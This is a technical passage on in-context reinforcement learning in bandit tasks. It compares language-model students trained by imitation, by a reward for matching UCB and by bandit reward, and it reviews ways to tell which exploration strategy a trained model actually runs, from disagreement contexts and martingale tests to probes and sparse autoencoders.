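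The teacher was UCB with a fairly small bonus of $0.5\sqrt{\ln t / n_j}$. One student learned by imitating about 32,000 worked examples that showed the calculation for each arm and then UCB's choice. Another student wrote its own reasoning and received a reward of 1 when its choice matched the one UCB would have made in the same context, and 0 otherwise. A third learned from the bandit's rewards. Training games lasted 50 rounds and test games lasted 300.

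The table gives the results for the larger model, tested on the same kind of bandit as in training.

| Player | Suffix failures from round 50 | Greedy frequency, first 50 rounds | Greedy frequency, all 300 rounds | Best arm chosen, all 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 25.0% | 90.0% | 98.3% | 71.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.0% | 67.0% | 85.2% | 78.5% |
| UCB (the teacher) | 3.1% | 83.3% | 95.4% | 80.6% |
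| Qwen, untrained | 0.0% | 48.7% | 65.4% | 63.1% |
| Qwen, imitation | 6.2% | 83.5% | 95.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen, reward for matching UCB | 7.8% | 85.4% | 97.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen, bandit reward | 1.6% | 78.3% | 91.7% | 79.8% |

Both models that learned from UCB equalled or beat it on regret, and the one trained to match its choices picked the best arm more often than UCB did. But both models also abandoned the best arm for good more often than UCB. A good average can hide these failures because a player that commits to an arm early gains a little in most games and loses a lot in a few.

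The differences in suffix failures between UCB and its students are small, though. In 64 test games each, UCB had two failures, the imitator four, the match-reward student five and greedy choice 16. If UCB and the match-reward student were equally likely to fail, a split of their seven failures at least as uneven as five to two would still occur about 44% of the time. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the students were worse than their teacher.

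Greedy frequency is clearer evidence because it is based on thousands of choices. Training made the model much greedier, but the imitator's rate was almost exactly UCB's, so most of its added greediness came from copying a fairly greedy teacher. The match-reward student chose greedily about two percentage points more often than UCB.

The smaller model already had suffix failures in 12.5% of games before training. Imitation reduced this to 6.2%, and the match reward left it at 14.1%. The match-reward student also earned clearly less reward than UCB. Its high failure rate could be left over from the untrained model.

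Both of the larger students agreed with UCB on more than 80% of choices in the first 50 rounds, with the imitator ahead. But UCB made the greedy choice in 83.3% of those rounds, so a purely greedy player given UCB's contexts would have matched it about as often. Evidence that a student has learned to explore has to come from the remaining rounds, in which UCB passed over the arm that looked best.

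### The altered formula

Better evidence for a change of strategy comes from what the match-reward student wrote. In 98% of its written reasoning, it gave the score of an arm as

$$\bar{x}_j + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_j + 1)}{n_j}}.$$

The standard formula has $\ln t$ in place of $\ln(n_j+1)$, so a neglected arm's bonus grows with the total number of pulls. In the altered formula, the bonus depends only on the arm's own pulls, so it stays the same while the arm is neglected and shrinks when the student pulls the arm.

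In one example from *When Greedy Wins*, the student uses $C = 1$. In a two-armed game where the better arm gave −0.1 on its only pull and the other arm averages 0.8, the better arm's score is then $-0.1 + \sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 0.73$. This score doesn't change as the game goes on, so the student never pulls the better arm again unless the other arm's average falls below that. The teacher's bonus for the same arm grows to about 1.03 after 68 pulls, which is enough for the teacher to try the arm again.

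The student did not strictly follow even this formula. In the printed example, it gives an arm with two pulls a bonus of 0.549, which is $\ln 3 / 2$ without the square root, instead of the correct 0.741. Still, the altered formula predicted the student's choices better than real UCB did. When the student departed from the altered formula, it chose greedily more than 86% of the time.

### Why a reward for copying UCB favored greed

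Copying UCB exactly would earn the full match reward in every round, so the reward does not favor greed in principle. The authors attribute the result to how UCB changes during a game. As its bonuses shrink, UCB increasingly chooses the arm with the highest average, and a student can then earn most of the reward by always choosing that arm. Exploratory choices are rare, and learning to predict them requires a harder calculation.

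The match reward also treats uncertainty differently from ordinary imitation. Suppose that the student cannot tell in which rounds UCB will explore. If UCB picks arm $a$ with probability $p(a)$, as far as the student can tell, and the student picks it with probability $q(a)$, the expected match reward is

$$\sum_a p(a)\,q(a).$$

The expected match reward is highest when the student always picks the most likely arm. If UCB makes the greedy choice 83% of the time, a student that always does so averages 0.83 per round. A student that also explores 17% of the time, but in rounds unrelated to those in which UCB explores, averages at most $0.83^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 0.72$. Under the logarithmic loss used in imitation, the best prediction would still give exploration a 17% probability. A student that can only partly predict its teacher will therefore tend to lose exploration under a match reward but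 keep it under imitation. The greedy frequencies in the table are consistent with this.

Arithmetic errors probably made the calculation even less rewarding. Early in training, the student often wrote the correct UCB formula but got the logarithms and square roots wrong. The paper suggests that training then penalized the formula for the arithmetic mistakes. The reward came only after the final choice, so it couldn't show which step of the reasoning was wrong.

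The constant $C$ may also have contributed. The teacher used 0.5, but the student's prompt did not give this value, and the student assumes 1 in the printed examples. For an arm with two pulls, the teacher's bonus is 0.61 at round 20 and 0.70 at round 50. The correct formula with $C = 1$ doubles these to 1.22 and 1.40, so a student using it would explore more than the teacher and lose reward. The altered formula gives 0.74. In this case, it imitates the teacher better than the correct formula over the 50 rounds of a training game, and its main defect appears only in longer games.

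Training thus gave the match-reward student a flaw that its teacher's UCB formula does not have and that perfect imitation could not have produced. The reward amplified UCB's preference for the best-looking arm.

In a repeat of the training on bandits with yes-or-no rewards, the match-reward student settled on another formula, $\bar{x}_j + C/\sqrt{n_j}$. This has the same form as the flawed rule in the data of Schmied and colleagues. A student trained on that data would be copying its source if it used the formula, but the source here was standard UCB, and the student arrived at the formula during training. A formula in a student's reasoning is therefore evidence of inheritance only if the student's source used the same formula.

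Imitation can also introduce new flaws. The larger imitator trained on yes-or-no rewards had no negative numbers in its training data, and on bandits with negative rewards it often added them up wrongly and then ignored its own result. On one such bandit, 78% of its choices were not the arm it had scored highest. Lowering all the rewards by 1 increased this to 89%, and raising them by 1 reduced it to 44%. The imitator cannot have inherited this fault from UCB, which handles negative rewards without difficulty. The authors attribute it to fine-tuning, which seems to have damaged the model's basic arithmetic.

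## How to tell which strategy a trained model is running

Two players can earn the same total reward and still explore differently. In the two-arm game, Thompson sampling earns an expected 7.00 over ten rounds. A second player tries B in the first round with probability 0.81 and then plays optimally, but otherwise stays on A for the whole game. Its expected total is also $6 + 1.24 \times 0.81 \approx 7.00$. Yet when B is the better arm, the second player never tries it in 19% of games, compared with 0.6% for Thompson sampling. The second player makes up for those games by trying B immediately in all the others, so the two players have the same average regret.

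Separating the two kinds of task makes the strategies only a little easier to tell apart. When B gives a reward of 1, the expected totals are 9.40 for Thompson sampling and 9.24 for the other player. When B gives 0, they are 5.40 and 5.51.

Strategies that make similar choices in every situation must earn similar rewards, so inferring similar rewards from similar choices is safer than the reverse. The total variation distance, used earlier to compare task distributions, can also measure how much two strategies' action probabilities differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each action.

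Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, prove that if this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ after every possible record, the expected totals over $H$ rounds differ by at most $R_{\max} H \varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible total. Two such players can share their random numbers so that they choose differently with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per round, and their games are identical until they first choose differently.

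### Comparing probabilities on the same context

The match rate works well when the reference algorithm is deterministic, as UCB is. When the reference randomizes its choices, the match rate favors greedy players, just as the reward for matching UCB did. At the start of the two-arm game, a greedy player agrees with Thompson sampling 60% of the time, while a perfect copy of Thompson sampling agrees with it only 52% of the time. Total variation distance ranks them correctly because it is 0 for the copy and 0.4 for the greedy player.

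Most small student models output a probability for every action, so an experimenter can simply read the probabilities. If the experimenter can see only the model's choices, they have to estimate the probabilities by running the same context many times. A hundred runs are enough to estimate a probability of 0.4 to within about 0.1.

Averaging over ordinary games can still hide a difference between strategies, because sensible strategies agree in most rounds. A sharper test is to pick contexts where the candidate strategies disagree.

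### One record and four strategies

Suppose a bandit has two arms, A and B, with yes-or-no rewards, and every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. So far, A has given 11 rewards in 20 pulls, and B has given 1 reward in 2 pulls.

Greedy choice compares the averages, 0.55 and 0.50, and picks A. UCB1 adds its bonuses, which gives

$$0.55 + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 22}{20}} \approx 1.11 \quad\text{for A and}\quad 0.50 + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 22}{2}} \approx 2.26 \quad\text{for B},$$

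so it picks B. Under Bayes' rule, the probability that B is the better arm is 10/23, so Thompson sampling picks B 43% of the time.

The Bayes-optimal choice depends on how many rounds remain. The expected reward from the next pull is $12/22 \approx 0.545$ for A and 0.5 for B, so with one round left the planner picks A. With three rounds left it picks B, because the expected total reward is 1.655 when starting with B and 1.644 when starting with A. A reward from B would raise its expected reward to 0.6, above A's, with two rounds left to benefit.

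| Strategy | Chance of B, one round left | Chance of B, three rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 0% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 43% | 43% |
| UCB1 | 100% | 100% |
| Bayes-optimal plan | 0% | 100% |

In principle, this one record, tried at two horizons, separates all four strategies, but the test requires a student that trained on games of different lengths and has information about the length of the current one. Choosing B, as the planner does, gains only 0.01 over choosing A, so a student trained on reward could choose A and lose almost nothing. And UCB1 pulls two arms with similar averages about equally often, so its logs would almost never contain a split of 20 to 2. A student of UCB1 that picked A here might have copied UCB1 well on every record it was trained on and extrapolated badly to this one, so a good test context has to resemble the training data as well as separate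 the candidates.

### Searching for disagreement

Wu and colleagues searched for such contexts by computer. In their game, the player has to name the hidden answer from four possibilities and can first buy noisy clues from six tools. Each purchase lowers the reward for a correct answer. The prompt gives the prior, the cost and reliability of each tool, and the budget, so the Bayes-optimal plan can be computed exactly.

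Small transformers learned this game by reinforcement learning, with no source algorithm to copy. Some were rewarded only for the final answer. Others were scored after each step on how much that step had increased certainty about the answer, minus its cost. The natural alternative to the Bayes-optimal planner is a one-step rule, which values each clue as if the player had to answer immediately after seeing it.

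Wu and colleagues started with 200,000 tasks and selected 1,024 contexts in which the planner and the one-step rule choose different actions and each prefers its own choice by at least 0.02. They fixed this selection before examining any trained model. The table shows how often the trained models agreed with each strategy.

| Training reward | Agrees with planner | Agrees with one-step rule | Neither |
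|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 88.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| Score for each step | 11.4% | 86.5% | 2.1% |
| Final answer, plus step scores that leave the best plan unchanged | 87.9% | 8.8% | 3.3% |

In a sample of these games, the planner earned 0.770 on average and the one-step rule 0.716, so reward would have separated them much less clearly. A further experiment gradually increased how much credit each step received for later progress. The models' choices shifted from the one-step rule towards the planner, and the planner became the closer match when the credit was between 50% and 70%. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same game described in words, also came closer to the planner or the one-step rule depending on its reward.

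The closest candidate on a list is not necessarily the right one. Wu and colleagues give a condition under which it is at least a stable answer. If every pair of candidates is at least $\Delta$ apart on the test contexts, and the model is within $\varepsilon$ of one candidate, then every other candidate is at least $\Delta - \varepsilon$ from the model. The first candidate is therefore the closest whenever

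$$\Delta > 2\varepsilon.$$

On a broader set of 4,096 contexts, the model trained on final answers was 0.043 from the planner, so $\Delta$ has to exceed 0.086. Another model, trained to copy the planner, was 0.018 from it and 0.214 from the one-step rule, so the planner and the rule are at least 0.196 apart, well above that threshold. But the copying model was only 0.075 from a planner that looks at most two clues ahead, so the two planners are between 0.057 and 0.093 apart, which may be too close. The model trained on final answers clearly looks more than one step ahead, but the evidence that it looks more than two steps ahead is weaker.

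Wu and colleagues also measured how precisely a network can copy an exploration rule by training a transformer to imitate UCB on four-armed bandits with up to 16 pulls. Its action probabilities differed from UCB's by 0.009 on average, compared with 0.490 for an untrained network. On records twice as long as those in training, the difference grew by only 0.010. This is more direct evidence of copying than any match between regret curves.

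### Changing the horizon, the tasks or the record

An experimenter can change one thing that affects some strategies but not others, instead of looking for special contexts. A planner's choices depend on the horizon, which here is the number of clues a player can still buy. Wu and colleagues raised this number from two to four without changing the evidence or the actions available at that moment. On the contexts they used, the change moved the planner's action probabilities by 0.204, those of the model trained on final answers by 0.187, and those of the model trained on step scores by only 0.021.

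The mix of training tasks affects any strategy that uses a prior. UCB1 has no prior, so perfect AD students of UCB1 should act alike on the same record even if they trained on different tasks. DPT students should act differently, because their prior comes from the training tasks. If B gave a reward of 1 in 10% of the training tasks instead of 40%, a perfect DPT student would try B in the first round 10% of the time instead of 40%.

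This comparison needs short records, because enough evidence outweighs any reasonable prior. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for estimation, not exploration. As data accumulate, an ideal Bayesian estimator with a suitably broad prior comes close to the best possible estimates on any new mix of tasks. A student that does well on unfamiliar tasks after many rounds may therefore still be using the prior from its training.

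Filling the context with another agent's record tests whether the student treats that agent's choices as evidence. UCB1, Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal planner use only the results of the pulls. A student that learned from experts may also infer that an arm pulled often is a good one. Suppose its experts picked the better of two arms 80% of the time. In the record above, A has 18 more pulls than B, which multiplies the odds that A is better by $4^{18}$, or about 70 billion. The student would pick A almost every time and look greedy. A record with 10 rewards from 20 pulls of A and 2 rewards from 2 pulls of B would distinguish this student from a greedy player, because the greedy player would pick B and the student would still pick A.

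### Two conditions for posterior sampling

All of these checks compare a model with particular candidates. Chen and colleagues asked a more general question, whether a trained model could be a posterior sampler with any prior at all. In their definition, a model is a posterior sampler if its action probabilities have the form

$$\pi(a \mid D) = \int K(a \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta,$$

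where $D$ is the record, $\theta$ the unknown task and $p(\theta \mid D)$ the belief about the task. $K$ is a fixed rule for acting once the task is known. In Thompson sampling, $K$ always picks the best arm.

Equal evidence must therefore produce equal action probabilities. In a bandit whose reward noise has a known form and size, the belief depends only on how often each arm was pulled and its total reward, so two records with the same counts and totals must lead to the same probabilities, whatever the order of the pulls.

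The other consequence concerns a model that continues the record from its own predictions, inventing both the actions and the rewards. Invented results contain no new information about the task. They may change the probability of an arm in any single continuation, but on average they must leave it where it was:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(a \mid D_{n+m}) \mid D_n\right] = \pi(a \mid D_n).$$

Here $D_n$ is the real record of $n$ rounds, and $D_{n+m}$ is the same record with $m$ invented rounds added. Because $\pi(a \mid D)$ is an expected value given the record, averaging $\pi(a \mid D_{n+m})$ over all possible longer records gives back $\pi(a \mid D_n)$. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

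In the two-arm game, for example, a Thompson sampler picks B with probability 0.4 before anyone has tried it. If the sampler simulates a pull of B, it gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, after which it would always pick B, and a reward of 0 with probability 0.6, after which it would never pick B. Its average probability of picking B after the simulated pull is therefore still 0.4. Simulating a pull of A also leaves that probability unchanged.

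Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had already used this property to test language models, though on prediction rather than choosing actions. They gave several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, 50 coin tosses to continue. Most models passed when they generated 25 more tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common with 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated within 50 steps.

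Falck and colleagues expected even a good approximation to Bayesian learning to show some deviation. If a model has a 1% chance of deviating at each step, it will do so at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations. They therefore drew their conclusions mainly from short continuations.

### The tests and their results

Chen and colleagues tested small four-layer transformers on a five-armed bandit with normally distributed rewards, a five-armed bandit with binary rewards, and a ten-armed linear bandit. Ordinary DPT predicts only actions, so it cannot continue a record of actions and rewards by itself. They therefore built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the optimal arm and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in logs of Thompson sampling, so it resembles AD trained on Thompson sampling.

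To test the equal-evidence condition, they changed records without changing any arm's count or total. The reordering test sorts the rounds from lowest reward to highest. A random shuffle would not have worked, because the test measures the average change in each probability, and replacing one random order with another can leave that average at zero even if order matters. The reward-replacement test sets each reward to its arm's average plus random noise, adjusted to keep the arm's total the same. They did not use this test for yes-or-no rewards, which can only be 0 or 1.

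Each test used 5,000 records, each from a different task. DPT and its two variants failed at every record length, both on records they had collected themselves and on records from other players. The largest p-value in these tests was 0.0002, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the true average change were zero.

For the drift test, Chen and colleagues took one starting record for each kind of bandit and each way of collecting records, cut it to various lengths, and generated 5,000 continuations of 50 to 450 rounds. DPT′ failed every test, and GDPT failed 78 of 80. The two tests GDPT passed (p = 0.099 and 0.094) both used yes-or-no bandits and records that the model had collected itself.

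The researchers also checked whether sensitivity to order was the main problem. They built order-blind versions of DPT and DPT′ by removing the information about each round's position and averaging over all the rounds, so sorting a record could have no effect. Both versions still failed every reward-replacement test on bandits with bell-curve rewards, and the order-blind DPT′ still failed every drift test.

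### What a failure means

A tiny p-value shows that a deviation exists but not how large it is. Suppose reordering changes the probability of one arm by 0.007 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across records. With 5,000 records, the standard error is about 0.0007, so the average is about ten standard errors from zero and the p-value is about $10^{-23}$, even though the shift is less than one percentage point. The test can also miss a large effect. If reordering raises the probability by 20 percentage points in half of the records and lowers it by 20 points in the other half, the average change is zero.

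Distances between action probabilities are more informative. Chen and colleagues plotted how far the models' probabilities were from those of Thompson sampling. On bell-curve rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, but the distance stayed above zero on records from another player. DPT′ showed the same pattern on such records. Both models performed much like Thompson sampling while making different choices, but the researchers set no threshold for a distance that would matter in practice. In Wu and colleagues' game, reordering the evidence moved the action probabilities by only 0.014 to 0.016. A consistent shift of that size would be enough for a model to fail a test with 5,000 records.

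The altered records were also unlike anything in training. Real rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3 around each arm's average, while the replacement noise had one of about 0.58. A training record would have its rewards in ascending order only by an extraordinary coincidence. Lee and colleagues' proof that DPT is equivalent to Thompson sampling assumes a perfect fit to the training distribution, so it doesn't cover such records. The unusual spread may also explain why the order-invariant versions failed. Rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same average as two rewards of 0.5, but their squares average 0.34 instead of 0.25, and a network can respond to that difference even if it ignores order.

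For DPT′, the drift test has a more basic flaw, because the model learned only the rewards of optimal arms. In the two-arm game, B is optimal only when it pays 1. If an ideal DPT′ imagines pulling B, it would therefore always imagine a reward of 1. After one imagined round, its average probability of B would be

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.64,$$

up from 0.40. Its action probabilities are exactly those of Thompson sampling, and it still fails. GDPT does not have this problem, since it learned the rewards of whichever arm the source pulled. Its failures are better evidence, although they come from a few starting records and from continuations much longer than those that Falck and colleagues considered fair.

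Even a valid failure on the drift test does not show what the model is doing instead. UCB and the Bayes-optimal planner are deterministic, so they pick each arm with probability 0 or 1. An arm's average probability can stay at 1 only if the player never leaves that arm, so any deterministic strategy that sometimes switches fails the test. In the two-arm game, for example, the planner's probability of picking B is 1 in the first round but averages 0.4 after one imagined pull.

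Passing does not prove good exploration either. In the two-box example, the self-deluding model was trained on an expert who knows where the prize is, and it opens each box with probability one half. When it simulates the outcome, it finds the prize in whichever box it opens and then puts probability one on that box. It simulates opening each box equally often, so its average probability stays at one half and it passes.

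The table lists the results expected from each ideal strategy on an ordinary bandit. Some of these strategies don't predict rewards, so for them the drift column assumes that a Bayesian model supplies the imagined rewards.

| Strategy | Same evidence in a new order | Average over imagined continuations | Fewer rounds left, same record | Different training tasks, same record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
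| Copy of greedy choice | Same | Drifts | Same | Same |
| Copy of UCB1 | Same | Drifts | Same | Same |
| Copy of Q-learning | Changes | Drifts | Same | Same |
| Posterior sampler | Same | No drift | Same | Changes |
| Bayes-optimal planner | Same | Drifts | Can change | Can change |
| Imitator of an expert with hidden knowledge | Same | No drift | Same | Changes |

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, is sensitive to the order of rewards because it moves the estimate part of the way towards each new one. If the estimate starts at 0 and moves 20% of the way each time, a reward of 1 followed by a reward of 0 leaves it at 0.16, while the opposite order leaves it at 0.20. A model that has learned to imitate Q-learning accurately should therefore fail the reordering test.

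No single column of the table identifies a strategy. The first two rows match in every column, so telling them apart requires a context like the one worked out above. The posterior sampler and the expert's imitator also match in every column, but a lopsided record from another agent would distinguish them. Every ideal strategy in the table except Q-learning passes the reordering test. The models of Chen and colleagues fail it, so they are not exact copies of UCB1, exact planners or exact posterior samplers, though they may still closely approximate one of them.

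### Evidence from weights and activations

Researchers can also look inside a network for the algorithm it runs. Most of this work concerns temporal-difference learning, in which a learner compares its estimate of a situation's value with the reward it then receives plus the estimated value of the next situation. The learner uses the difference, called the temporal-difference error, to correct its original estimate.

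In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) worked out weights that make each layer of a simplified transformer perform one such correction. They then trained a network to estimate values on many random tasks. Its weights converged to the ones they had worked out, although they trained it only to make good estimates and the same kind of network can run other methods. But the network only evaluates a fixed way of acting and never picks an action, so it does not explore.

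Liang and Lai compared the weights of networks that improve a policy with the weights predicted by theory. After training on 5,000 random tasks, the relevant weights had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the theoretical ones, which means they matched up to an overall scale. On 100 new tasks, the networks' rewards closely tracked those of the algorithms they had learned from. This is strong evidence of copying, but a rule outside the network handled exploration by picking a random action 10% of the time, so the network learned only how to use the experience it was given.

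Other studies examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a context. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the activations, to recover the belief about the hidden answer. The probes worked almost equally well on the model that behaved like the planner and the one that behaved like the one-step rule, with normalised errors of 0.021 and 0.024. The two models encoded nearly the same beliefs but made opposite decisions. Finding Bayesian beliefs in a network therefore does not show that it explores Bayes-optimally.

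A probe can also find information that a network never learned to compute, as Mikulik and colleagues found when their translations worked on untrained networks. Wu and colleagues' probes, by contrast, recovered an algorithm's internal quantities with errors below 0.02 on networks trained to copy that algorithm, but with errors of around 0.9 to 1.0 on untrained networks. For the network trained to copy UCB, those quantities were each arm's number of pulls and total reward, which UCB uses to compute its exploration bonus.

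Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a small game with two choices per episode. They used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of a Q-learning model fitted to Llama's choices. When they switched this feature off, Llama's performance fell significantly and its choices looked less like Q-learning. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation alone because it shows that the model uses the feature.

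This finding is also about learning from rewards. The researchers chose the actions at random in the first 7 of 30 episodes to make exploration easier, and the prompt encouraged Llama to explore more at the start, so the experiment does not show whether Llama would have found the good rewards unaided.

A network may also run a strategy that no one has considered as a candidate. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on navigation-like planning tasks inspired by rodent behavior and found that its strategy matched neither standard planning nor standard value learning. The network stored intermediate results in its memory of earlier steps and retrieved them when it had to decide. Researchers who compared its choices with those of the standard strategies would still have found one that fit best.

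An experimenter could use the probes to test exploration internally, on the record of 20 pulls of A and 2 of B. Suppose a probe locates where a student of UCB1 stores each arm's pull count. If the experimenter raised the stored count for B from 2 to 20 and left the averages and the total number of rounds unchanged, UCB1's score for B would fall from 2.26 to 1.06, just below A's 1.11. A student that computes the bonus should then switch from B to A.
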